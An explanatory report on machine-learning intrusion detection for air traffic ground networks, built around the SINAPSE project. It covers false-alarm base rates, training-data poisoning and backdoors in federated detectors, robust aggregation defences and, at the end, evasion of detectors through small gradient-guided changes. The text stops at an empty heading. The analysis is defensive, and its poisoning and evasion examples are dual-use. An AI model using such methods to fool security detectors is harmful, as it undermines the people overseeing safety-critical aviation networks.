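Radio stations and control centres exchange position reports, clearances and airline messages over a ground network. Attackers can flood this network with traffic or take over a machine connected to it. The network is also a convenient place to act on an alarm, because the equipment that forwards messages can also block them.

SINAPSE, a European research project that ran from May 2020 to October 2022, designed a ground network that would detect hostile traffic and change how it forwards data in response. CORDIS's *New AI software defends aeronautical systems against cyberattack* lists the partners as ALTYS Technologies, the Spanish navigation provider ENAIRE, the control-centre supplier Frequentis and the University of Bradford.

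### A network run by a central program

In a traditional network, engineers configure each router and switch separately, often in its manufacturer's own format. Software-defined networking (SDN) instead uses a central program, the SDN controller, which has a view of the whole network and sets the rules that the devices follow. As Ali, Hu and colleagues explain in *SDN Augmented Network Management for Future Avionics Communications Network* (2021), the devices then only forward packets, the small units into which a network divides data.

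Each rule specifies which packets it applies to and what the switch does with them. For example, a rule might make a switch drop everything from a certain address for five minutes, or send all traffic for a control centre over a different cable. The SDN controller usually installs these rules through OpenFlow, a protocol that *Detection and Mitigation of DoS Attacks in Software Defined Networks* (2020) describes as the leading implementation of SDN.

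One program could not easily manage an aviation network that covers many countries, so SINAPSE divided the work into layers. *Federated Learning Augmented Cybersecurity for SDN-Based Aeronautical Communication Network* (2025), by members of the Bradford team, describes a version with three domains. In each domain, several area controllers manage the switches and routers, and a domain controller manages the area controllers. The domain controllers share updates on the state of their networks, but each has a full view only of its own.

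For each connection, the detector receives a list of traffic statistics, such as the duration, the amount of data sent and the number of recent connections to the same machine. A neural network uses these numbers to classify the connection as normal (0) or an attack (1). The SDN controller can then install a rule that drops the suspicious traffic or reroutes it, for instance to a machine that inspects it more closely.

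Statistics of this kind can reveal a flood, or an intruder trying one machine after another. They are of little use against a single forged clearance, which is about the same size as a genuine one. The rules also have no effect outside the ground network. Ziazi and colleagues sent their false clearances from a software radio, and a message sent straight from an attacker's antenna to an aircraft never passes through a switch that could drop it.

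### The SDN controller as a target

When a switch receives a packet that no rule covers, it normally sends the SDN controller a request for instructions. An attacker can exploit this by sending large numbers of packets with constantly changing false addresses. Each new address triggers another request, so the flood uses up the controller's computing power as well as the cables' capacity. A flood sent by many machines together is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

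The Bradford and ALTYS researchers began with this threat. The project's publications listed on CORDIS include a 2019 conference paper by Ali, Benamrane and colleagues on using AI to protect an SDN-based avionics network from DDoS attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on AI based Intrusion Detection System for Heterogeneous Wireless Communications* (2020), Ali, Hu and colleagues explained that central management can make the SDN controller a single point of failure. They considered a deep neural network as the defence, then degraded it by poisoning its training data.

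Centralisation helps the defender because the SDN controller receives statistics from many places, so it can detect a flood that looks small at each entry point and block it at all of them. But an intruder who took over the controller could use the same central control to drop every clearance in a domain.

In a case study, Whitworth proposes putting a learned detector inside the SDN controller to stop attackers while they are still exploring the network. However, a flood that overwhelmed the controller could also disable this detector. A detector on separate hardware would keep working, but it would still need a working controller to install its rules.

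SINAPSE's layers limit the damage from a single failure. If one area controller stops, the others can continue, and switches can often keep applying the rules they already have. However, if all the domains run the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and backup copies would have the same flaw.

### An attack detector without aviation traffic

The Bradford team had no aviation attack data to train on. Fun Hu, the team's leader, says in the University of Bradford's *Bradford Renduchintala Centre for Space AI develops system to combat air traffic* that the team used open datasets and that the next stage would be tests on real aeronautical traffic.

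The team's 2025 paper still used an open dataset, NSL-KDD, a refined version of a 1999 dataset. It describes each connection by 41 values, including the number of failed logins. The researchers used about 29,000 samples, in which denial-of-service was the only type of attack. They gave 40% of the data to each of two simulated aircraft and kept 20% for testing. The server combined the aircraft's models by federated averaging and went back to the last good version whenever accuracy stopped improving.

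| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1, trained alone | 76.1% | 64.0% |
| Aircraft 2, trained alone | 83.4% | 79.1% |
| Federated detector | 96.1% | 92.0% |

The paper concludes that federated learning performs better than the alternatives, but its table mostly shows the benefit of more data, because each aircraft that trained alone had only half the training data. A detector trained on the pooled data would have been the relevant comparison. The server also trained the initial model on the full training set, which a real federated server would not have.

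The paper gives all its error rates as below 0.1%, which cannot be correct because its accuracy of 96.1% means that 3.9% of the verdicts were wrong. The figures were probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so that 0.05 meant 5%. The paper also swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives. Its accuracy, its precision and an F1 of about 95% together imply a false positive rate of roughly 5%. At that rate, an IDPS would block about one genuine connection in 20 and do more damage than most attackers.

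The researchers expect the method to work similarly on avionics traffic, but traffic from a 1990s office network is weak evidence for that. Failed logins have little relevance to CPDLC, and the simulation left out delays, limited bandwidth and lost data, which are common on aircraft links. The simulation also lacked a simple baseline. An aeronautical network has a limited set of legitimate senders, so a list of permitted addresses might stop many floods without machine learning.

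### Forecasting lost connections

SINAPSE had much better data for another task, forecasting provider aborts. A provider abort is an ATN disconnection that originates in the communication network or the radio link (Aviation Today, 2016). European rules adopted in 2009 introduced CPDLC for flights above about 28,500 feet, and airlines and navigation providers then reported frequent disconnections, according to SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*.

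After a disconnection, the crew goes back to voice and may have to log on again by hand, as Bensalem describes for one business jet in *Loss of CPDLC connection with momentary DATA LINK CPDLC FAIL CAS message*. Kanaan Abdo of ALTYS told CORDIS that confirming that the link is lost can take up to six minutes, and that crews cannot carry out controllers' datalink instructions during that time.

The project team trained a model on CPDLC data captured live from the operational ATN. The model forecast disruptions ten minutes ahead in what CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* calls a targeted use case. In the slowest cases, that would give a controller 16 minutes more notice than waiting for confirmation. The controller could send an important clearance early or arrange voice contact, and a future network might move the aircraft to another link.

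Ten minutes' warning is useful only if the forecasts are reliable, and the final report does not give rates for missed disruptions or false warnings. A model that constantly predicted trouble would also forecast every abort. However, a false warning does little harm if the response is only to prepare to use voice.

This result is not evidence that the same network could detect attacks. An abort leaves a record, so a forecasting model can have many labelled examples, and anyone can check a forecast within ten minutes. But hardly any recordings of real attacks exist, and a successful forgery may leave no record because the connection works normally while it carries the false message.

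The causes also behave differently. Congestion and poor coverage tend to build up or recur in the same places and do not change in response to the model, whereas an attacker can strike without any build-up and change methods after being caught. The two tasks overlap when an attacker breaks a connection, as in the session-ending attack on CPDLC in the US vulnerability database. An abort that the model did not predict might then be a weak reason to investigate, since the model will also miss ordinary aborts.

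According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the forecasting method does not depend on the underlying network technology, so it could be used on newer networks. The model would probably need retraining, because a new link will fail for different reasons. SINAPSE also predicted the signal strength of satellite links by combining records of their performance with regional weather data. In later work outside the project, *Satellite Connectivity Prediction for Fast-Moving Platforms* (Yan and Mafakheri, 2025) uses machine learning to predict connectivity for aircraft and other vehicles that have to switch often between satellites or beams.

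### A filter for the model's output

A badly wrong forecast could lead an automated network to make things worse, for instance by moving traffic off a healthy link. SINAPSE therefore studied a safety filter, a set of rules written by experts that automatically labels each of the model's predictions valid or invalid. Only predictions labeled valid would influence the network.

CORDIS does not list the rules, but a filter could, for example, reject a predicted signal stronger than the satellite can produce, or a forecast based on weather data that is several hours old. Engineers can read and test such rules one by one, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. The filter only has to recognise clearly unreasonable predictions, so it does not need to be better than the model at forecasting.

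However, the filter will pass a wrong prediction that looks reasonable. For example, a forecast of a moderate signal breaks no rule, even if the link then fails. The filter can also reject a correct prediction of an unusual event, and these events are often the important ones.

The idea is harder to apply to an attack detector because a verdict that a connection is hostile, unlike a signal strength, can't be checked against physical limits. Rules could instead restrict what the network does with the verdict, so that a wrong one can't cause the worst outcomes. For example, a rule might forbid the network to block emergency messages or to cut off an aircraft that has no working voice channel.

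### What SINAPSE built and what came after

| Part of the design | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of provider aborts | Tested with live CPDLC data; monitoring deployed on navigation providers' networks |
| Forecasts of satellite signal strength | Model trained on link and weather data |
| Attack detector with federated learning | Prototype tested on public datasets |
| Safety filter | Studied as a concept |
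| Layered SDN controllers for the future ATN | Architecture design |
| Fully automated security management | Demonstrator proposed as a next step |

The parts that dealt with ordinary failures got further than those that dealt with attackers. The main reason seems to be a lack of data, as it was for the onboard filter that the vACCINE project abandoned. The SINAPSE partners wanted airlines and navigation providers to share operational data for training, and wanted pilot projects on working networks to follow.

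No such pilot of learned blocking seems to have followed by late 2026. The closest research successor is Bradford's 2025 simulation. On the commercial side, Frequentis' *ATM-Grade Networks* (2026), a product brochure, describes an SDN-compatible network for air traffic control. It sends duplicate copies of a data stream over independent networks and changes path automatically when one fails, and Frequentis promises availability above 99.999%. For security, it detects anomalies and sends alerts automatically, and a dedicated team then coordinates containment. The product thus automates its response to faults but leaves people in charge of the response to attacks. That division looks sensible, since sending a second copy of a message does almost no harm if there turns out to be no fault.

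General SDN research has gone further with automation. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a system that monitors traffic, diagnoses attacks and applies countermeasures by itself. The network administrator specifies beforehand which actions it may take.

### From a log entry to a block

An IDPS can do several things short of blocking:

| Response | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false | Weakness if the attack is real |
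|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The system saves the evidence for later | Storage and an analyst's time | The attack continues |
| Warn | A controller or security engineer sees the alarm | Some attention | The person may ignore it or react too late |
| Ask for voice confirmation | Controller and crew check the message by radio | A radio call and a short delay | An attacker may also interfere with the voice channel |
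| Quarantine | The system holds the message until somebody releases it | A delayed message | Holding works only if the message passes through the system |
| Block | The system deletes the message or cuts the connection | A lost message, or a lost link | The attacker may find another way in |

Quarantining a message delays it, and a late clearance can be hazardous because traffic may have moved into the cleared level since the controller issued it. A quarantine therefore needs a time limit, after which the message expires and the controller has to send a new one. Late delivery is a known problem even without attackers. Aviation Tech Today's *Data Comm* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration had to fix late delivery of CPDLC messages to aircraft en route.

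Europe already has a form of blocking run by people. In 2015, agencies working with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, created what is now the Logon List. Honeywell's *CPDLC Issues in Europe* (2020) names four navigation providers that used it to restrict CPDLC logons to aircraft whose avionics had acceptable abort rates. People make the decision before the flight, based on past performance, and an excluded crew knows it has to use voice. A learned detector that cut a connection during a flight would offer none of these advantages. Even so, the makers of affected equipment had cause to complain. Honeywell points out that its avionics had passed every certification check and that growing traffic had since strained the network.

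### Blocking a genuine clearance or passing a forged one

If an IDPS wrongly deletes a controller's clearance to climb, the aircraft stays at its old level until the controller notices that the crew has not replied and calls them by voice. The harm is usually a delay and some extra work, especially over land, where controllers prefer voice for urgent instructions.

Deleting a climb clearance is worse if the system tells the controller that the message arrived, or if the climb was meant to move the aircraft out of another's way. It is also worse over the ocean, where voice contact may depend on HF radio and take minutes. Any IDPS that deletes a clearance should therefore notify the sender at once.

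If the system lets through a forged clearance to climb, a crew that follows it may enter a level that another aircraft occupies. The two aircraft could collide, but several safeguards would have to fail first. The crew might question the instruction, the controller might see the unexpected climb on radar, and the collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft might issue instructions to separate them. Over the ocean, a controller may have no radar and learn of the climb only from the next position report.

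One forgery could therefore do far more harm, but the harm from wrongful blocking grows with the number of messages blocked, and at the extreme the IDPS causes an outage. SITA's *VDL works. Now we need to act on that evidence* describes a summer in which several CPDLC outages, none caused by VHF Data Link itself, forced about 20% of Central European traffic to reroute in the peak months. SITA sells datalink services and has an interest in stressing their importance, but an IDPS that cut off many aircraft at once would presumably have similar effects.

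### How many alarms would be real

The right response also depends on how likely an alarm is to be real, and that likelihood is low when attacks are rare. The best ADS-B detector of Ngamboé and colleagues has a false positive rate of 1.8% and a recall of 98.4%. If it examined 100,000 genuine windows of messages and 10 attacked ones, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms and 10 real ones.

| | Windows | Share flagged | Alarms |
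|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 100,000 | 1.8% | 1,800 |
| Attacked | 10 | 98.4% | 9.8 |

The detector catches nearly every attack, but only 9.8 of about 1,810 alarms are real, or 0.5%. If half of the windows were under attack, as in the researchers' test, the same detector would be right in about 98% of its alarms. The difference comes entirely from the rarity of attacks. In general, if a share p of all windows is under attack, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, then

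share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The false positive rate would have to fall from 1.8% to about 0.01% for half the alarms in the example to be real. Raising the recall to 100% would make almost no difference.

The security researcher Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, more than 20 years ago. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on ordinary networks, a false positive rate of 1% produces thousands of false alarms a day and can make a detector unusable. At one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

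An air traffic controller's workload would depend on how many aircraft the detector monitors. If it monitors 100 and classifies each one again every 50 messages, or about every eight minutes, it will raise a false alarm roughly every four and a half minutes. Controllers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones. This would probably be a reasonable response, since about 183 alarms are false for every real one.

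The same ratio gives a rough test for automatic blocking. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the general point that missed attacks and false alarms carry unequal costs. If q is the probability that an alarm is real, blocking does less expected harm than passing when

q × (harm of passing a forgery) > (1 − q) × (harm of blocking a genuine message)

With the numbers above, blocking is justified only if passing one forgery does more than 183 times as much harm as blocking one genuine message. That might be true of a climb clearance in busy airspace, but probably not of a routine change of radio frequency. The figure of 183 is only an illustration, because the error rates come from aircraft tracks and nobody has measured comparable rates for clearances in service. The calculation also assumes that blocking and passing are the only choices. Confirming a clearance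 by voice does far less harm than blocking a genuine one and prevents most of the harm from a forged one, so it would often be better than either blocking or passing the message.

### Combining independent checks

Requiring a second check to agree can make alarms more credible. Suppose the second check examines the radio signal and has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90% (invented figures). If the two checks err independently, their rates multiply, giving a combined false positive rate of 0.018 × 0.01 = 0.00018 and a combined recall of 0.984 × 0.9, or about 89%.

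| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Attacked windows flagged, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track check alone | 1,800 | 9.8 | 0.5% |
| Both checks agree, independent errors | 18 | 8.9 | 33% |
| Both checks agree, linked errors | 540 | 8.9 | 1.6% |
| Either check is enough | 2,782 | 10.0 | 0.4% |

The second row is a large improvement, with 99% fewer false alarms and about one more missed attack. However, it assumes that the two checks are independent, which is a strong assumption. In the third row, the second check wrongly flags 30% of the genuine windows that the first check has already flagged, instead of 1%, and most of the benefit disappears.

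Errors from different checks can easily be linked. A faulty receiver may corrupt both the reported position and the signal measurements. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings may both lack examples of the same kind of flight. Running one detector again on the next window helps even less, because a 50-message window that moves forward one message at a time shares 49 messages with the previous window. The best checks to combine use different evidence, such as a track detector and an independent radar position. Researchers should measure how often the checks are wrong together on genuine traffic, since this can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

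Requiring both checks to agree also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. When an attacker spoofs an aircraft's satellite navigation, the aircraft's radio fingerprint is still genuine, so a system with this requirement would miss nearly every such attack. It makes more sense for the rule to depend on the response. An alarm from either check could be enough to log an event, while blocking could require agreement between checks that can both detect the attack.

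*Anomaly Based Intrusion Detection for an Avionic Embedded System* (2018) describes a detector for aircraft computers that follows a similar sequence. Its three modules detect an anomaly, confirm that it is an attack, and only then send an alert.

### Who should decide

When a clearance looks suspicious, the most informative check is often to ask the controller whether it is genuine. The controller knows what instruction he or she gave, and that doesn't depend on any training data. Software can do part of this check by looking for the message in the centre's log, and the controller can call the crew if the message isn't there.

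Alarms about packet floods should go to network security staff, who can trace the source. Controllers are poorly placed to judge these alarms because nothing on a traffic display shows whether a connection is hostile. If the response might interrupt the datalink, the controller needs to know, preferably before it does.

Some attacks on the network will be too fast for anyone to approve each response. People can instead set rules in advance, as the administrator does in *Autonomous Cyber Defense*. The rules might let the system automatically limit traffic from an unknown address but require a person's approval before it disconnects an aircraft. CORDIS's description of SINAPSE leaves open how much to automate. The project's next steps include both an "intelligent and fully automated" system for managing security and further study of how to keep a human in the loop.

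If operators approve automatic blocking in advance, they have to allow for an attacker who triggers it deliberately. *Examining the security of DDoS detection systems in software defined networks* (2019) presents a technique that made learned detectors classify 100% of benign flows as malicious. If an IDPS blocked everything it flagged, an attacker could use such a technique to make it cut off genuine traffic. Automatic blocking therefore needs a limit that the detector can't override, such as a maximum number of connections the system may cut before a person has to approve the next one.

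## Attacks that corrupt the training of the detector

An attacker who wants false messages to get through can poison the detector before it examines live traffic. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, or the model updates in federated learning, so that the detector learns the wrong rule. Because the damage is in the network's weights, engineers may find nothing wrong with the software or the equipment even while the detector misses attacks.

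### How false data get into training

Most ADS-B detectors learn from open recordings. Akerman and colleagues took all five of their datasets from OpenSky, where volunteers register their own receivers and report their locations. An attacker can get a false message into such an archive by transmitting it near a legitimate receiver, or by registering a receiver and uploading messages that no aircraft sent. ADS-B has no authentication, as Ngamboé and colleagues stress, so nothing in the message itself shows that it is false.

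Habler and Shabtai trained each of their route detectors on only 54 to 80 flights, so one false flight would make up 1% to 2% of the training set. A few false tracks would be a tiny share of a day's European traffic.

Traffic patterns change, so operators have to retrain a detector from time to time, and each retraining gives an attacker a new opportunity. The simplest way to collect new data is to keep whatever the current detector accepted. If a gradual attack got through, the next version learns it as normal and may then accept a slightly larger falsification. In their poster, Khan and colleagues present continuous training as a strength of FL-Guard, their detector for LDACS, because the model adapts quickly to changes in aircraft messages, but it would adapt just as quickly to false messages.

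In federated learning, an attacker needs to control only one participant. An insider at an airline, or an intruder in its training system, can alter the airline's labels or change the weights of its model before they go to the server. A 2026 call for proposals from the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society includes this threat. A paper attached to the call warns that compromised drones can submit poisoned updates or plant hidden flaws in the shared model.

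### Lower accuracy or a single blind spot

Some poisoning makes the detector worse in general. It may miss more attacks or raise so many false alarms that controllers stop using it. The operator has a fair chance of noticing either problem, because the detector also does worse on ordinary tests.

A backdoor is a flaw planted in a detector that makes it fail only when its input contains a particular trigger, which only the attacker knows. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a European project on security at ports and airports, gives the example of a camera system that overlooks people carrying weapons only if they are also wearing a neon green sweater and red trousers. The equivalent on a datalink would be a detector that catches every forged track except those with one harmless-looking feature.

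Backdoors are the more serious threat to a safety service. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, so a detector with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. The attacker can also wait months before using the backdoor.

### Experiments on aviation detectors

In an early test of poisoning, SINAPSE researchers Ali and colleagues (2020) corrupted the data used to train a deep neural network that was meant to protect a future avionics network. Accuracy, precision and recall became significantly worse, as did the mean square error (the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer). The abstract does not give the size of these changes.

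The training data came from NSL-KDD (the abstract misprints the name as "DSL-KDD"), the collection of general internet traffic that the same team used again in 2025. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of detector depends on clean training data. It doesn't show how much false datalink traffic an attacker would need, or how easily the attacker could get it into a training set.

The choice of model may also affect how much poisoning harms a detector. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* compared four kinds of classifier under several poisoning strategies, using three datasets from networks of connected devices. Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, stayed fairly stable, while logistic regression and deep neural networks got worse. This is a concern for aviation, where most recent detectors are neural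 networks.

*ADS-Bpois* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends poisoning attacks to deep-learning models that detect anomalies in aircraft tracks from ADS-B data. These models are unsupervised and learn what is normal from recordings that their designers assume are genuine. The attacker has no labels to falsify, but any false track in the recordings becomes an example of normal flight.

A rough calculation shows how a small amount of false data can affect the alarm threshold. In the earlier example of the rule that Chevrot and colleagues use, the mean error plus three standard deviations, the threshold was 0.050. Now suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1% of the training windows are false and that each has an error of 0.200:

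| | Clean training data | 1% false windows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Threshold | 0.050 | 0.083 |

The mean hardly changes, but the standard deviation doubles, and a window with an error of 0.060 no longer raises an alarm. Habler and Shabtai's threshold, the 95th percentile of the training errors, would barely move, ending up at about the 96th percentile of the genuine errors. The drawback is that a detector with this threshold flags about 5% of ordinary windows. Neither kind of threshold helps if the network learns to rebuild the false tracks accurately, because those tracks then produce errors as small as those of genuine flights.

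### Whether federated learning protects against poisoning

Khan and colleagues state that they used federated learning in FL-Guard "to protect the system from adversary and poisoning attacks", but FL-Guard combines the updates by plain weighted averaging, and the poster reports no poisoning experiment. CORDIS's *Software defined networking architecture augmented with Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes SINAPSE's sharing of models without data as a further improvement in security.

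Suppose five participants with equal amounts of data return values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20 for one weight. The average is

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 20) / 5 = −3.2

which is nowhere near what the four honest participants sent. The fifth participant could produce any average it liked by sending a different number. It could also claim to have more training data than it has, which would increase its influence under the standard formula, and the server couldn't check the claim because the data never leave the participant.

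Federated learning protects the privacy of the data, but with plain averaging it doesn't protect against poisoning. *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* (2026) notes that private training isn't automatically robust.

The two aims can conflict. *Federated Learning Augmented Cybersecurity for SDN-Based Aeronautical Communication Network*, the Bradford team's 2025 paper, mentions encrypting the participants' updates so that nobody can infer facts about their data. In the usual form of this protection, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so it can't detect that one of them was −20.

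### Replacing the average

If the server has access to the individual updates, it can use robust aggregation, which combines them by a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. The simplest such rule takes the median of each weight. In the example the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the fifth participant sent −20,000.

The median fails when half or more of the participants are dishonest. If three of the five sent −20, the median would be −20. With only two participants, as in the Bradford simulation, the median is the same as the average and offers no protection. Sweden's 11 control centres could tolerate five dishonest ones, provided the centres are independent. If an airline enters each of its aircraft as a separate participant, an intruder who takes over the airline's training system controls all of them at once. It is therefore safer to count organisations than aircraft.

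Dishonest participants can also do harm with plausible values. The median then stays within the honest range, but small shifts in thousands of weights can add up over many rounds. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which optimised attacks got past both the median and Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours.

Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, give the most useful comparison of these rules, although their detector monitors the internal network of a car. They simulated ten participants with 20,000 messages each, and made up to four of them dishonest. The dishonest participants swapped the labels "benign" and "attack", exaggerated their updates, or planted a backdoor. Without an attack, every rule had an F1 of about 0.91. With four dishonest participants,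 the results were:

| Rule | F1, swapped labels | F1, exaggerated updates | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.693 | Fell sharply | Over 95% |
| Median of each weight | Fell | 0.911 | Over 95% |
| Geometric median | 0.880 | 0.913 | Over 95% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.887 | Similar to the medians | 4% |

The geometric median treats each participant's whole set of weights as one point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours, then averages only the updates with the lowest scores.

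The last column matters most. Under the median, the detector kept a high F1 on clean data but still let through more than 95% of the messages that contained the trigger, so an operator looking only at the F1 would have concluded that the defence had worked. Multi-Krum probably did better because it can exclude a suspicious participant completely, whereas both medians let every participant have some effect on the result. However, Multi-Krum requires the server to assume in advance how many participants are dishonest, and a wrong guess could weaken the protection.

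Uddin and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. Against exaggerated updates, discarding three values at each end instead of one raised its F1 from 0.655 to 0.831. With four dishonest participants, discarding three can still leave one extreme value in the average. *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), by contrast, found the trimmed mean more robust than Krum on two datasets from connected devices. The best rule evidently depends on the attack, the data and the settings. Nobody has compared these rules on datalink messages.

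Another approach, clipping, limits the size of each update. If the five values above are changes to a weight and the server allows none larger than 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the average rises from −3.2 to 0.4, which is still well below 1.0. *FedWGCA* (Fahim-Ul-Islam, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted clipping in a detector for drones. It reports up to 7.23% better accuracy and 10.14% better recall than plain averaging and three variants that mainly address training speed and differences between participants' data. The comparison did not include a median or Multi-Krum, so whether clipping works better than either is unclear.

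### What honest differences cost

All these rules treat an unusual update as suspicious, but an honest participant may send one because its traffic is unusual. Suppose four centres over land return updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an oceanic centre honestly returns 3.0. The average is 1.4 and the median is 1.0. The median would be the same if the oceanic centre had returned 1.1, so using it discards most of what that centre learned about its own traffic. The shared detector may then flag ordinary oceanic flights.

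This is a general weakness. *GuardFed* (2025) explains that statistical defences identify outliers by comparing updates, which works much less well when participants' data differ. The car experiment probably understates the problem for aviation, because its participants differed only in their proportions of attack messages. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not represent different vehicle models or manufacturers.

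An operator could group similar centres and train a detector for each group, but small groups tolerate fewer dishonest members. The median can tolerate five dishonest centres if all 11 of Sweden's centres train together, but only one per group if they split into groups of three or four.

IEEE AESS made resistance to poisoning one of five challenges in its 2026 call. The call offers up to $25,000 for each funded proposal, and solutions are due on 22 October 2026. The drone framework in the attached paper still combines updates by federated averaging. The paper lists robust aggregation among the framework's protections and proposes to measure how far accuracy falls as the share of malicious participants grows, but it reports no such measurements.

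### Testing updates on fixed reference data

The server can test each update on data that no participant can change, instead of comparing the participants with one another. An honest oceanic centre can then pass despite its unusual weights, as long as the reference data include oceanic flights. *GuardFed* describes such methods as more resilient than purely statistical ones.

Muallem and colleagues provide some evidence from a simulation with three participants and general network traffic. Each participant trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, and the server combined all 300 trees into one detector that decided by majority vote. One participant reversed some of its training labels. The researchers then tested the combined detector and the dishonest participant's own model on the same reserved data:

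| Labels reversed by the dishonest participant | Accuracy of its own model | Accuracy of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The combined detector was unaffected because 200 uncorrupted trees outvoted 100 corrupted ones. Muallem and colleagues point out that this protection comes from the voting and expect plain averaging of weights to be more vulnerable. The test would expose the dishonest participant at 40%, but at 20% its model made only about 14 more errors per 10,000 examples, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

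The 84% accuracy reported with 60% of the labels reversed is doubtful. Reversing a random 60% of the labels gives the same result as reversing all of them and then changing 40% back. The model should therefore be wrong about as often as the model trained with 40% reversed is right, which would put its accuracy near 2%. Perhaps the program reversed only the attack labels, which would fit the paper's remark that the model learns to treat attacks as benign. The results also come from a single run.

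A reference test for a datalink detector would need realistic attacks and genuine flights confirmed by radar or another independent source. It should stay secret, because a dishonest participant who knew its contents could prepare an update that passes it. It also has to stay fixed, because an attacker can poison a test set that takes in new traffic automatically in the same way as the training data. When routes and procedures change, the operator can add a new set and keep the old one for comparison.

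Even a good reference test is weak against backdoors, because it measures performance only on the examples it contains, and the defender doesn't know which trigger to include. Multi-Krum's 4% suggests that reference tests and robust aggregation should be used together, since they fail in different ways.

### Tracing data and undoing the damage

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it. SINTRA recommends logs that nobody can alter, covering every stage from the sensor to the final result. It also proposes a reputation score for each sensor. If a sensor freezes, drifts out of calibration or replays old signals, its score drops sharply and the system isolates or ignores its data. The report gives no test results for these measures. A patient attacker could also run an honest receiver for months to earn a good score.

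OpenSky's records identify the receiver that reported each message, so a researcher can remove everything from a receiver found to have reported false data. But the records don't show whether a real aircraft sent a message, so the data still need an independent check, such as radar or the pattern of receivers that Jansen and colleagues used.

Such checks suit training data particularly well because they don't have to run in real time. Jansen and colleagues needed a median of 38 minutes to detect an aircraft led one degree off course, which is far too slow for a controller but fast enough for cleaning old recordings. For CPDLC, a navigation provider can compare recorded clearances with its centres' logs of sent messages and discard any clearances that don't match.

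Rollback returns the detector to an earlier version. The server in the Bradford simulation does this when accuracy has not improved over the last three versions. The team added this rule to keep training from making the detector worse, and did not test it against poisoning.

The rule should stop an attack that visibly lowers accuracy, provided the test data are clean. It would not stop a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged or lets it improve. It also rejects the combined update as a whole, so one dishonest participant could cause a rejection in round after round and prevent the honest ones from improving the detector. Testing each participant's update before combining the updates would avoid these repeated rejections.

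Rollback is harder once the detector is in service, because the operator has to know when the poisoning began. If false data entered in March and somebody discovers them in September, the August version is no safer than the current one. The operator needs to have kept earlier versions and a record of the data used to train each. The February version may also raise more false alarms, because it was not trained on the summer's traffic.

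## Attacks that disguise false messages from a trained detector

An attacker who can't poison a detector's training can still try to evade the detector once it is trained. Evasion means altering hostile input so that the detector accepts it as normal. Because this changes only the messages and leaves the detector intact, clean training data don't protect against it.

### Why a small change can be enough

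A detector divides inputs into those it accepts and those it flags, and the border between the two groups is its decision boundary. An evasion attack tries to make small changes to a false message so that it crosses this boundary and the detector accepts it.

The simplest example is a linear detector, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. Suppose it has four inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 (all numbers are invented):

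| Input | Weight | Original value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | −2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| **Total score** | | **0.20 (flagged)** | **−0.20 (accepted)** |

Each value moved by only 0.05, but always in the direction that lowers the score, so the score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.40. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel out.

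When a detector has more inputs, an attacker can lower its score with smaller changes to each one. The autoencoder of Chevrot and colleagues takes 150 numbers per window. In a linear detector with 150 inputs and the same average weight, changing each value by about 0.0013 would lower the score by 0.40. Weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs, so the real advantage is smaller, but many tiny changes can still lower the score a lot.

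A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The textbook one-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's output is. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, and ε is the size of the step, so each input moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For the linear detector above, with "attack" as the correct answer, the formula produces the altered values in the table.

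The gradient changes as the input moves, so stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate it after each one.

### What the attacker has to know

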